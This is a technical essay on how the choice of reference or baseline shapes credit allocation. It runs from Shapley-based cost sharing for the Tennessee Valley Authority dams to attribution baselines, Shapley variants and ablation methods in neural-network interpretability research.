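Navigation's charge is 26% lower if power came first than if nothing did. It is about 61% of power's charge in both rows that list the two, so the choice of starting point affects prices substantially but has very little effect on how these purposes rank.

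### Separable costs-remaining benefits

Water engineers usually divide such bills with a method that uses both references. The separable costs-remaining benefits method first charges each purpose its incremental cost, which engineers call its separable cost. It then divides what is left of the bill in proportion to the gap between each purpose's stand-alone and incremental costs. With $c(i)$ for the stand-alone cost, $s_i$ for the incremental cost and $c(N)$ for the whole bill, purpose $i$ pays

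$$x_i = s_i + \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}\Bigl(c(N) - \sum_j s_j\Bigr), \qquad r_i = c(i) - s_i$$

The gap $r_i$ is the "remaining benefit". For the dams, the gaps add up to 364,488, and the unassigned cost is 222,630, about 61% of that total. Each purpose's share is therefore its incremental cost plus 61% of the gap between that and its stand-alone cost: 117,476 for navigation, 99,157 for flood control and 195,951 for power.

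These charges are all within 2,000 of the Shapley values, whereas treating flood control as already built moved navigation's charge by almost 15,000. *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943) notes that, for the agency's first three dams, even a large change in how the common costs are divided has a much smaller effect on each purpose's share of the total.

Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, trace the method to one that the Authority considered in the 1930s. The method is still in use. The Bureau of Reclamation adopted it in 1954 and used it again for the final cost allocation of the Central Valley Project, a system of dams and canals in California, according to the bureau's *Central Valley Project Final Cost Allocation Study Frequently Asked Questions* (2020).

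The method has an odd flaw, which is that a cost overrun can lower a purpose's charge. Young demonstrates this by supposing that the full system costs 515,000 instead of 412,584, with the other entries in the table unchanged. If the cost then rises by another 3,000, power's charge falls by 169. The overrun raises each of the three incremental costs by 3,000, a total of 9,000, so the part divided in proportion to the gaps shrinks by 6,000. Power has the largest gap and gets most of that reduction. The Shapley value would charge each purpose another 1,000.

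### The core as a range of defensible answers

The core is the set of allocations that cover the bill exactly and charge no group of purposes more than the group's stand-alone cost:

$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = c(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \le c(S) \ \text{ for every group } S$$

As Young recounts, J. S. Ransmeier proposed these limits in a 1942 study of the Authority, before game theorists developed the idea. The limits also imply minimum charges. If flood control and power together can't be charged more than 367,370, navigation must pay at least the remaining 45,214, its incremental cost. In general, charging no group more than its stand-alone cost is equivalent to charging every group at least its incremental cost, provided the charges add up to the total cost.

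Navigation's share of the dams' cost can be anywhere from 45,214 to 163,520, flood control's from 33,763 to 140,826, and power's from 110,977 to 250,096. The two references give the ends of each range. An analyst with no good reason to prefer either reference could report these ranges instead of a single figure. If the fraud monitor's score were measured against a message with neither a link nor a password request, the link would get between 0.3 and 0.5, and the request would get the rest of the 0.7.

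The three charges are linked because together they must cover the full cost. If the charge to navigation is at its minimum, the other two must total 367,370. The midpoints of the three ranges add up to only 372,198, so they are not a possible allocation.

The ranges can also be too wide to show which purpose is the most expensive. Navigation could pay 163,520, power 110,977 and flood control 138,087 without any group exceeding its limit, although the Shapley value gives power a much larger share than the others. In Young's version, with a total of 515,000, there is less saving to divide, and the ranges shrink to 147,630–163,520 for navigation and 213,393–231,191 for power. Power then pays the most under every allocation in the core. Its upper limit is now below its stand-alone cost, because navigation and power together can pay at most 378,821, and navigation must pay at least 147,630 of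 that.

Each purpose in the original table adds less cost when more of the others are already present. Young calls such cost functions concave, and they always have a nonempty core that contains the Shapley value. Tijs and Driessen report that most of the Authority's cost problems were concave. The 515,000 version is not concave, and its Shapley value falls outside the core. It charges navigation and power a combined 380,105, although a system for those two alone would cost 378,821.

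The core can also be empty. In the dam table, this happens once the total passes 519,647, the cost of building one system for flood control and another for navigation and power, but at that point the joint project is not worth building anyway. Young gives an example in which cooperation is worthwhile and the core is still empty. Serving one user costs 6, serving any two together costs 7, and serving all three together costs 11. The cheapest alternative for all three is to serve two together and one alone, which costs 13. In the core, no pair can be charged more than 7. Adding the limits for the three pairs gives 21 and counts each user twice, so the three users can be charged at most 10.5 in total. This is less than the bill of 11, so an analyst who planned to report the core would have no range to give.

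Staying within the core also does not guarantee sensible behavior when costs change. Young proves that, with five or more participants, any method that always chooses from a nonempty core will sometimes lower a participant's charge because a group containing that participant has become more expensive. In his example, the core contains only one allocation both before and after the change, so reporting the whole core would not avoid the problem.

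### The Swedish water study

Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, tested these methods on 18 municipalities in southern Sweden that could share a water supply. Costing every combination would have taken 262,143 estimates, so they merged the municipalities into six groups. They warn that dividing the bill among the groups, and then within each group, may give a different result from dividing it among all 18 directly. The choice of parts can therefore affect the allocation even if the reference and rule stay the same.

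The joint system would cost 83.82 million kronor. The six stand-alone costs add up to 108.61 million and the incremental costs to 61.38 million, so the joint cost again lies between the two totals. The planners of the real project chose to divide costs by population. Under that rule, the group around Malmö, the largest city, would pay 34.22 million in the study, although it could supply itself for 20.81 million.

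More elaborate methods could overcharge larger coalitions. Three neighboring groups could build their own system for 27.26 million, but the separable-costs method would charge them 29.80 million and the Shapley value 27.69 million, even though the core was not empty. The separable-costs method can overcharge a coalition because it uses only the cost of serving each group alone and the cost of adding each group last. Young and colleagues conclude that no method is best in general, but that the separable-costs method "may be one of the worst" by their standards of fairness.

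### What belongs inside the cost function

All of these methods start from a table of costs, and someone has to decide which costs to include. Young and colleagues call a cost direct if a municipality would incur it whatever the others did, as with the pipes under its own streets. It seems natural to leave direct costs out of the table and bill each municipality for its own.

The boundary is not always clear. Some of the Swedish municipalities had to pump water up to a local reservoir. The pumps stood inside one municipality, but their size, and therefore their cost, depended on the pressure at which the shared regional network delivered the water. The researchers assumed the same delivery pressure under every arrangement, so they could treat local distribution as a direct cost and exclude it. They describe the definition of a cost function as "always somewhat arbitrary in practice" and recommend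 a method whose results don't depend on where the analyst draws this boundary.

Dividing by population does depend on whether direct costs are included in the shared bill. Suppose the northernmost group has 12% of the residents and direct costs of 5 million kronor. The group pays all 5 million if these costs are kept out of the shared bill, but only about 0.6 million if they are included, because the other groups pay the rest.

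Covariance is the property that prevents this. Suppose an analyst multiplies every cost by $a$, for instance to change the currency, and adds a direct cost $b_i$ to every group that contains participant $i$. A covariant method then changes participant $i$'s charge from $x_i$ to

$$a x_i + b_i$$

Each participant pays its own direct cost in full, and the division of the joint cost does not change. The Shapley value has this property, called covariance, because it satisfies additivity and the dummy axiom. The direct costs form a separate cost function in which each participant adds its own direct cost regardless of the order in which participants join, so its average contribution equals that cost. In a model, adding a term that depends on one feature alone likewise changes only that feature's attribution.

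The separable-costs method is covariant in the form given above, since a direct cost raises $c(i)$ and $s_i$ equally and the gap between them stays the same. In practice, the method replaces $c(i)$ with the purpose's estimated benefit if the benefit is smaller, on the grounds that nobody would pay more than a service is worth to them. This cap explains why Young and colleagues find the method sensitive to direct costs in some cases.

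The dam table can show the size of the effect. In another example, Young supposes that navigation is worth 125,000, less than its stand-alone cost. With this cap, navigation pays 99,706. River terminals that only navigation needs would add 20,000. If navigation pays for them separately, its total is 119,706. If an accountant puts them in the cost table and leaves the benefit at 125,000, navigation pays 108,716, and flood control and power cover the other 10,990. Subtracting the 20,000 from the benefit whenever the terminals are outside the table would make the two totals equal.

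Covariance covers only some changes of starting point. There are two ways to account for a flood-control system that already exists, and they give different answers. The first subtracts the 140,826 already spent from every entry that includes flood control. By covariance, navigation and power still pay 117,829 and 193,998.5, and flood control receives a refund of 40,069.5 for letting them share its system. The second makes the existing system the reference, as in the earlier calculation. Flood control then gets no refund, and navigation and power together pay 40,069.5 less. Covariance applies only to the first method, because it covers a change in one participant's own cost but not the removal of a participant from the bargaining.

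### From dams to neural networks

Incremental cost corresponds to the effect of removing one part from a full system, which leave-one-out measures for a training example and ablation measures for a component. Stand-alone cost corresponds to the effect of adding one part to an empty system, such as restoring a single component in a network where every other component has its reference value. Components that perform the same function, like duplicate training examples, look important when restored alone and unimportant when removed alone.

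The reasons for the core's limits carry over less well to networks. A city that faces a charge above its stand-alone cost can refuse to join and build its own waterworks. A network component pays nothing and cannot leave, even if its attribution exceeds the effect it has alone. Young and colleagues consider the minimum charge fair even when participation is compulsory, but its purpose is to stop one user from subsidizing another, and components have no money to lose. For a network, the only reason to report a core-like range is that it describes the model's behavior usefully.

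The core will not always work for a model's components, because they can interact in ways that the dams' purposes did not. Suppose two components produce an output of 1 together and nothing separately. Each has a stand-alone effect of 0 and an incremental effect of 1, so the core would require each to receive at most 0 and at least 1. The analyst could reverse the inequalities and treat the output as a profit, guaranteeing each group at least what it produces alone. Any nonnegative split of the 1 would then be acceptable. But the reversed test fails for two redundant components that can each produce the whole output, since each would be owed 1 and there is only 1 to divide. A network may contain pairs of both kinds, and then neither version of the core works for the whole network.

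Components can also have negative effects, whereas adding a purpose in the dam table always raises the cost. A component that suppresses another component's signal lowers the output of the full network but does nothing in an otherwise empty one, where there is no signal to suppress.

The dam engineers also redesigned the system for every row of the table. Their figure for navigation alone is the cost of the cheapest navigation system, which need not resemble a multipurpose dam without its turbines. Ablation, by contrast, removes part of a network and leaves the rest unchanged, even though the rest was trained to work with that part. Leave-one-out with retraining is closer to what the engineers did, because the new model adapts to the remaining examples.

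## Experiments that vary the reference for input attribution

Researchers can measure how much the reference matters by changing it while holding the model and input fixed. They have done this mostly with image classifiers, because they can display the attributions as a map of each pixel's credit.

### Why a black reference gives black pixels no credit

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tried different references on Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients gave the black parts of a killer whale no credit, because a feature that matches its reference always gets zero attribution. Any single-color reference has the same effect on pixels of its own color.

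This is reasonable if black stands for missing information, but a network may well recognize a killer whale partly by its black skin. The article considers four alternatives, each with its own drawback:

| Reference | How to build it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Give each pixel the allowed value furthest from its actual one | Still contains a lot of information about the image |
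| Blurred | Blur the image | Pixels that resemble their neighbors may get less credit |
| Uniform noise | Give each pixel a random color | Some pixels match by chance and get little credit |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the image | Same as for uniform noise |

Averaging attributions over many random references reduces the effect of chance matches. The article averages over 500 references at a time, and also tries real training images instead of noise.

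The article compared the references on 1,000 correctly classified images by replacing the pixels with the most credit and recording how far the network's output for the correct class fell. With a good map, the output should fall quickly. Training images and uniform noise beat most other references. The blurred reference did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. In a different test, which replaced a whole box of pixels around the center of the credited area, all the references scored about the same, and only slightly better than a random map.

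The article also gives reasons to distrust such tests. Replacing pixels creates images unlike any the network saw in training, so the output may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the lost pixels mattered. Judging maps by eye can also mislead. In one example, the brightness of each image's top left corner encoded which digit it showed, and a network learned to rely on that corner. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced a more sensible-looking map than a method that correctly highlighted the corner.

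### Shifting every input by a constant

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) changed the encoding of images without changing what the network computes. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to compensate. A neuron in that layer computes $w^\top x + b$ before its nonlinearity. If every input changes from $x$ to $x + m$, replacing $b$ with $b - w^\top m$ keeps the result the same. The two networks therefore make identical predictions and have identical gradients.

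Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gave different maps for the two networks because zero means black in one network's input encoding and white in the other's. The maps were identical when the reference was an image filled with the dataset's lowest pixel value, which is black in both encodings.

Attribution with a black reference also failed under other shifts. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image and compensated in the same way, the checkerboard appeared in the attribution map. When they used a hand-drawn cat instead, a cat was visible in the map for a digit.

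Kindermans and colleagues present this as a failure of the attribution methods, but if the analyst also added the cat to the reference, the map would not change, by affine scale invariance. The problem still matters in practice because anyone who controls the preprocessing could change an explanation without changing any predictions. They point out that a viewer would notice a cat in an image map but might miss a similar distortion in a language or audio model.

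Recoding a category can have the same effect in tabular data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) attributes a linear model's prediction for a man to his height, weight and gender. With a reference of zero, gender receives an attribution of 0 if the data record men as 0, and −10 if they record men as 1, although the two versions of the model are equivalent. Using the average as the reference removes the discrepancy, but it compares the man with someone who is half male and half female.

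### Tabular data

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, using five datasets covering motion sensors, card fraud, crime rates, spam and reoffending. They combined four attribution methods with six references: a constant, a sample of training data, and the four references in the table above. They then replaced the features given the most credit with random noise and measured the fall in the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

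No reference was best everywhere. On average, the constant, the training sample, the blurred reference and Gaussian noise all did about equally well. Uniform noise and maximum distance often did not clearly beat a random control, even though uniform noise had been among the best references for images. Haug and colleagues suggest that these two references lie too far from real data. This is plausible for tables, where drawing each value independently can easily produce an impossible row. But on the fraud data, all six references did equally well.

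The constant's good result supports a zero reference less than it appears to, because Haug and colleagues had standardized the continuous features, so a constant of zero would also be each one's average. They also used networks with a single hidden layer, since deeper networks tend to absorb noise in the input. The results may therefore not carry over to larger models.

### Deletion tests need a reference too

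A test that deletes pixels must replace them with something, and the replacement is itself a reference. In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) measured how much this matters. They computed maps from five references and tested each map using all five as replacements, on about 1,000 photographs. Their attribution method approximates Baseline Shapley by moving pixels from the reference to the actual image in random groups instead of one at a time. The score is the network's average output for the class as pixels are replaced in descending order of credit, so lower is better.

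| Reference for the map | Replace with black | White | Average color | Noise | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | **0.011** | 0.183 | 0.128 | 0.055 | 0.160 |
| White | 0.172 | **0.011** | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.120 |
| Average color | 0.090 | 0.070 | **0.014** | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| Noise | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.018 | **0.005** | 0.037 |
| Blurred | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.017 | **0.016** |

In every column, the map whose reference matches the replacement scores best. For Integrated Gradients, the matching reference was best or tied for best in four of five columns. The black-reference map beats all the others when the test replaces pixels with black, but when the test replaces them with the average color, it scores 0.128, not much better than the 0.160 from deleting pixels in random order.

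Baseline Shapley credits a pixel with the effect of changing it from its reference value to its actual value, and a deletion test with the same reference reverses that change. Such a test can compare allocation rules under an agreed reference, but it can't show which reference is right. Benchmarks with known correct answers have a similar limitation. *XAI-Units* (2025) derives its correct attributions from the formulas of its models, but relative to a reference, which is zero by default.

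Schut and colleagues also tested the idea that a reference is safe if the model's output for it is near zero. For a picture of a toucan, the network gave all five references a toucan probability below 0.5%, yet the five attribution maps looked different. A near-zero score, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan advise checking for, therefore fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the pixels.

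### Filling in missing inputs from all the data or only from matching cases

Many analysts fill in absent inputs with values from real data, but they disagree about which data to draw from. Let $X$ be a random case from the data. The marginal version of the Shapley value uses

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S;\, X_{N\setminus S})\bigr]$$

and the conditional version uses

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

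The marginal version draws values for the absent inputs from all cases, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that match on the inputs kept. Both give the average output when no inputs are kept and the model's actual output when all are kept. Both therefore attribute the same total, the actual output minus the average, and can differ only in how they divide it among the inputs.

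In the hiring example, the conditional version gave half the credit to lifting ability, which the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. They trained it on ten inputs from each of 442 patients, and the trained model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional version still credited the other seven inputs, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero credit.

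The conditional version also works poorly when few cases match. If a patient's value for every input is unique, fixing any one input leaves only that patient in the comparison. The first input fixed then gets all the credit, so averaging over orders gives all ten inputs equal shares. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data caused this. Counting nearby values as matches avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on the distance allowed. Sundararajan and Najmi got different results with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations.

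Supporters of the conditional version reasonably reply that an explanation should stay close to realistic inputs and respect the dependence between features, as *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) recounts. On this view, credit for a blood test the model ignores reflects a real correlation, since knowing the result would help someone guess the model's prediction. The marginal version may evaluate the model on combinations of values that no patient has. Its defenders answer that an explanation of a model should describe the model rather than the population.

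Which version to use depends on the question, but the conditional version can seriously mislead anyone who wants to know how changing an input would affect the output. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model $f = 100x + y$ and three equally common cases, where $(x, y)$ is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The conditional attribution to $y$ is about 16.1 for (1, 0) and about −7.9 for (1, 1), even though raising $y$ raises the output. This is because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, so a low $y$ is a sign of a high output.

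An auditor checking whether a model uses a person's gender should therefore prefer the marginal version or Baseline Shapley. The conditional version is more useful for finding which other features carry the same information. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the conditional and marginal versions agree if the features are independent.

### Proposals for a principled reference

Averaging over many references assumes that the chosen distribution represents a lack of information. The deletion tests on tabular data counted against averaging over uniform noise, so averaging is not enough without a suitable distribution. An average can also hide how much the attribution depends on the reference. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the first input's attribution was 0.5 with a reference of (0, 0) and −1 with a reference of (0, −3). The average, −0.25, matches neither value, so an analyst who averages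 should also look at the spread.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, derive a set of references from the Shapley value. They start with a default reference, set random groups of features to their actual values, run Integrated Gradients from each resulting reference to the actual input, and average the results. The method assumes that Integrated Gradients from a partly filled-in input approximates the effect of adding a feature to that group. It also needs a default value for the features left out, so the user must still choose a reference.

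Liu and colleagues first tested their method on small maze problems with 12 or 20 parts, for which they could calculate the true Shapley values. It ranked the parts more accurately than Integrated Gradients with a zero, average or random reference. The method could have failed this test, but the test measures only how closely it matches the Shapley values, not whether the default reference was a good one. On 500 photographs, removing the pixels given the most credit had about the same effect under their method as under the zero and average references. They still conclude that their explanations are better, partly because the maps follow the outline of a bird or the features of a face, but the digits with the telltale corner show why this is weak evidence.

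Hentschel instead defines the reference by the model's output, and proposes explaining why the model made this prediction and not a neutral one, which is what it would predict with no information about the case. The neutral prediction is the average outcome for a model that predicts a number, and the overall frequency of each class for a classifier. Since many inputs can produce a neutral prediction, the method averages Integrated Gradients over real inputs, giving the most weight to those whose predictions are closest to neutral. It then adjusts the weights so that the average prediction for the references is exactly neutral.

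The prediction for an average input isn't necessarily neutral. Hentschel gives the example of $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where the two inputs are independent and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 2, but the output for the average input is 1, so the total to divide among the inputs depends on which of these is used as the reference.

The same example shows an odd consequence of choosing references by their output. Among inputs with a neutral prediction, $x_2$ averages 0.44, so a case where $x_2$ is 0, the average over all the data, receives an attribution of −0.44 for it. Using all the data as the reference would give an attribution of 0. Hentschel regards the −0.44 as real structure in how the model departs from neutrality. But the model just adds $x_2$ to the rest, so it seems strange to say that an average value of $x_2$ lowered the prediction.

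Hentschel also compared references on two real datasets. For a classifier of small images of handwritten digits, the overall importance of each pixel under the neutral reference correlated at 0.989 with the result of averaging over all the data, but at only 0.754 with the result from a black image. For a model of house prices, the neutral reference and the all-data average correlated at 0.996. Individual explanations agreed less well. The neutral reference and the all-data average picked different top pixels for about 45% of the digits, and the top feature differed for 17% to 20% of the houses, depending on the comparison. An analyst who wants a general ranking of features can probably use any realistic reference, but the choice matters more for explaining a single decision.

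These comparisons could not have shown that the neutral reference was wrong, because Hentschel counts any departure from that reference's attributions as bias in the other methods. The speed test was fairer. Explaining 1,000 house prices took 1.5 seconds with the neutral reference and 18.7 seconds with the all-data average, but the neutral method used about 120 reference inputs and the average used 1,000. On the digits, the all-data average typically needed only about 8% more references to reach the same precision, so much of the speedup may come from using fewer references.

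### What an attribution implies about nearby inputs

People often read attributions as predictions. If income received positive credit in a lending decision, they expect a higher income to raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions from complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, cannot support this reading in general. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function.

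A single input is enough to illustrate the proof, because completeness then forces the attribution to equal $f(x) - f(x')$. Suppose the reference is 0, the actual value is 1, and two models both output 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual value. The first model's output rises steadily, including beyond the actual value, while the second's climbs to 2 at the halfway point and then falls, and is still falling when the input reaches 1. The input's attribution is 1 in both models, but raising the input slightly further would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because a flexible class of models includes some that depend on only one input.

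The theorem covers any two patterns of behavior near the actual input. As long as the reference distribution puts some weight outside that neighborhood, a sufficiently flexible class contains a model with each pattern and the same attribution. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. For any test that relies only on the attribution, it follows that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

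Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a pattern that is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting one that is absent. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, and no test based on the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off. Switching to another distant reference doesn't help, because the proof covers them all.

This is a worst-case result, and networks trained on real data might behave better than networks constructed for a proof. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. For Integrated Gradients, a reference of all zeros generally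 did worse than one with every feature at its minimum, but both were often near chance. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

Schut and colleagues reply that their method is complete and linear and still does very well in deletion tests, so these properties do not limit performance on every task. The two findings are compatible because a deletion test measures what happens when features move to their reference values, which is also what the attribution measures. Bilodeau and colleagues study small changes around the actual input, and the attribution mixes the effects of those changes with the effects of moving the rest of the way to the reference.

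For questions about nearby inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend simply trying them. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the input, and an analyst wants to know whether changing one feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Testing $n$ random values in that range gives no false alarms and detects the effect with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

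With $L = 1$, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five evaluations give a probability of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 for a probability above 90%.

An analyst can also get a reliable attribution by using a specific alternative input as the reference, one that differs from the original in only one feature. That feature is then credited with the whole change in output, but the analyst can compute this change by running the model on both inputs, without an attribution method.

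### Words in a prompt and sentences in a model's reasoning

Attribution for a language model may credit its output to the words of the prompt. Deleting a word changes the sentence's grammar and the position of every word after it. Deleting "not" from "do not send the file" reverses the instruction rather than just removing a piece of information. Replacing a word with another measures the effect of using one word instead of the other.

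Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an analyst may want to know how much one sentence of that reasoning affected the answer. The analyst can cut the text just before the sentence and have the model write a new sentence and continue to an answer, repeating this many times. The reference is then what the model would otherwise have written at that point. The model also rewrites everything after the sentence. If the analyst instead deletes the sentence but keeps the later text, the test may show almost no effect when a later sentence repeats the deleted one's conclusion.

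Resampling still leaves a choice about which replacement sentences to count. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time when it keeps a certain sentence. When it writes a new one, 80% of the replacements express the same idea in other words, and with those the model is still right 90% of the time. The other 20% say something different, and with those it is right only 30% of the time. Compared with all the replacements, which average 78%, the original sentence gets credit for 12 percentage points. Compared with only the replacements that say something different, it gets credit for 60. The 12 points measure how much accuracy depended on the model writing this particular sentence, given that it would usually have expressed the same idea anyway, and the 60 points measure how much accuracy depended on the idea.

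## Experiments that vary how a model component is removed

Ablation replaces a component's activation with another value, because later layers require some input in its place. The component's measured effect therefore depends on the replacement value.

### Five replacement values

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads (components that carry information from one word's position to another), writes an activation as an average plus a deviation:

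$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts, and $\delta(x)$ is its activation on input $x$ minus that average. Suppose the average is 5, the deviation on this input is 0.5, and the output is the activation multiplied by a weight of 1. The component then contributes 5.5.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Change in output | Question it answers |
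|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5.5 | How much does the output depend on everything the component sends? |
| Mean | 5 | 0.5 | How much does it depend on what the component sends for this input in particular? |
| Counterfactual | 4.5, from a paired input with a different right answer | 1.0 | How much does it depend on the component telling these two inputs apart? |
| Resample | The activation on an input drawn at random | 0 if the draw is 5.5, 1.0 if it is 4.5 | How much does it depend on the component responding to this input rather than another? |
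| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | 0.5, if the loss is the squared change in output | How much does the model need the component to respond to its input at all? |

Optimal ablation could choose zero or the average as its constant, so its loss on the data used to choose the constant is never higher than the loss from using either of them. In this example the best constant is the average, but the two can differ if later layers respond to the activation in a more complicated way.

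Papers use these names inconsistently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses "resample ablation" for the method labeled counterfactual ablation in the table, so readers need to check where the replacement activation came from.

Changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of two components. Suppose a second component has an average of 0 and a deviation of 2. Zeroing changes the output by 5.5 for the first component and 2 for the second, while mean ablation changes it by 0.5 and 2, respectively.

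The result of zeroing also depends on how the network stores its constants. If an engineer subtracts 5 from every value the first component sends and adds 5 to a constant term in the next layer, the network's outputs stay the same. But zeroing the component now changes the output by 0.5 instead of 5.5, while the results of mean and counterfactual ablation don't change. Kindermans and colleagues found the same problem with shifted pixel values.

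Counterfactual ablation has a blind spot of its own. Running the model once per component is slow, so many studies use attribution patching, which estimates the counterfactual effect of every component $c$ at once:

$$\hat{e}_c = \bigl(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\bigr)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $x'$ is the paired input and $L$ measures how strongly the model favors the right answer. A component with the same activation on both inputs gets no credit, just as a black pixel gets none when the reference is a black image. If the two inputs are "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", neurons that activate on addition problems may have the same activation on both, so they would get no credit even if the model couldn't add without them. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied this kind of method to a dictionary of 425,984 features in Gemma 2 2B, only about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example could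 receive credit, because the others had the same activation on both inputs.

### Breaking a working run and restoring a broken one

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an analyst can copy activations in either direction between two runs, one on the original prompt and one on a corrupted prompt that lacks the information needed for the right answer. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the original run to test whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts an original activation into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient.

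Breaking measures a component's incremental effect and restoring measures its stand-alone effect, so the two tests disagree when components interact. Suppose a pair of components produces an output of 1 when working normally and 0 when both are corrupted:

| How the two components combine | Break one in the working run | Restore one in the broken run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | Output falls by 1 | No change |
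| Either is enough | No change | Output rises by 1 |

An analyst who runs only one of the tests will therefore miss one kind of pair. With two components, the average of the two tests is the Shapley value, which is one half for each component in both rows.

Researchers use similar tests on a circuit, a small set of components that is supposed to account for a behavior. They can knock out the circuit and leave the rest of the network alone, or keep the circuit and replace everything else. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) did both by zeroing attention heads in a Llama model with about one billion parameters. Keeping only the circuit preserved 57% of the model's accuracy, and knocking it out reduced accuracy by 35%. For a comparison group of heads labeled "near-zero", the figures were 44% and 4%. The two groups therefore looked fairly similar in the keep-only test but clearly different in the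 knockout test.

On the three-billion-parameter model, the near-zero group scored higher than the circuit in the keep-only test for several languages. This may be because zeroing all the other heads also removes some that interfere with the right answer. The keep-only scores varied more under zeroing than under mean ablation, the paper's main method.

The analyst must also decide which connections to keep. Makou and colleagues compared two versions of the keep-only test on circuits for copying a sequence of words. One version kept every outgoing connection of each selected component, and the other kept only the connections selected by the circuit-finding algorithm. Keeping every outgoing connection gave accuracy scores up to 85 percentage points higher for the same circuit.

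### Rerunning a study with a different ablation

Three earlier papers established that the choice of ablation matters. Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 that different ways of corrupting a run can lead to different conclusions about which components are important. In 2024, Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, and Miller and colleagues showed that a circuit's score can depend heavily on how the test removes components. Studies from 2026 have superseded these papers as a guide to how much the choice matters, because they use more recent models and check whether changing the ablation changes a study's conclusions as well as its scores. None of the 2026 comparisons below tests optimal ablation, so they neither confirm nor replace Li and Janson's proposal.

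*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether a circuit found for one task matters specifically for that task. It covered six tasks, including addition and science questions, and five models with two to four billion parameters. A task's circuit consisted of the units that ranked in the top 10% by attribution in at least half of the examples. The study then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

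The study repeated these tests with mean ablation, using averages over corrupted versions of the task's inputs. In the table, necessity is the accuracy lost from removing the circuit minus the accuracy lost from removing the same number and type of randomly chosen components, divided by the model's original accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed. EAP-IG is a version of Integrated Gradients for components, and RelP replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one.

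| Units and attribution method | Necessity: zero | Necessity: mean | Specificity gap: zero | Specificity gap: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Whole components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Single neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The average effects changed only modestly, though some individual results changed more. For the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, the specificity gap of the EAP-IG neuron circuits rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points. The ordering of effects was also fairly stable. Across 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, the accuracy drops under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97 for whole components and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. Both ablations support the same conclusion, that circuits made of whole components are barely specific to their task and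 circuits made of neurons are much more so.

This is good evidence about testing circuits but little evidence about finding them, because the study used the same circuits in both rounds and had found them by comparing each input with a corrupted partner. Using a different reference at that stage might have selected different units. Changing the attribution method did. Whole-component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (the number of shared units divided by the number in either circuit), whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

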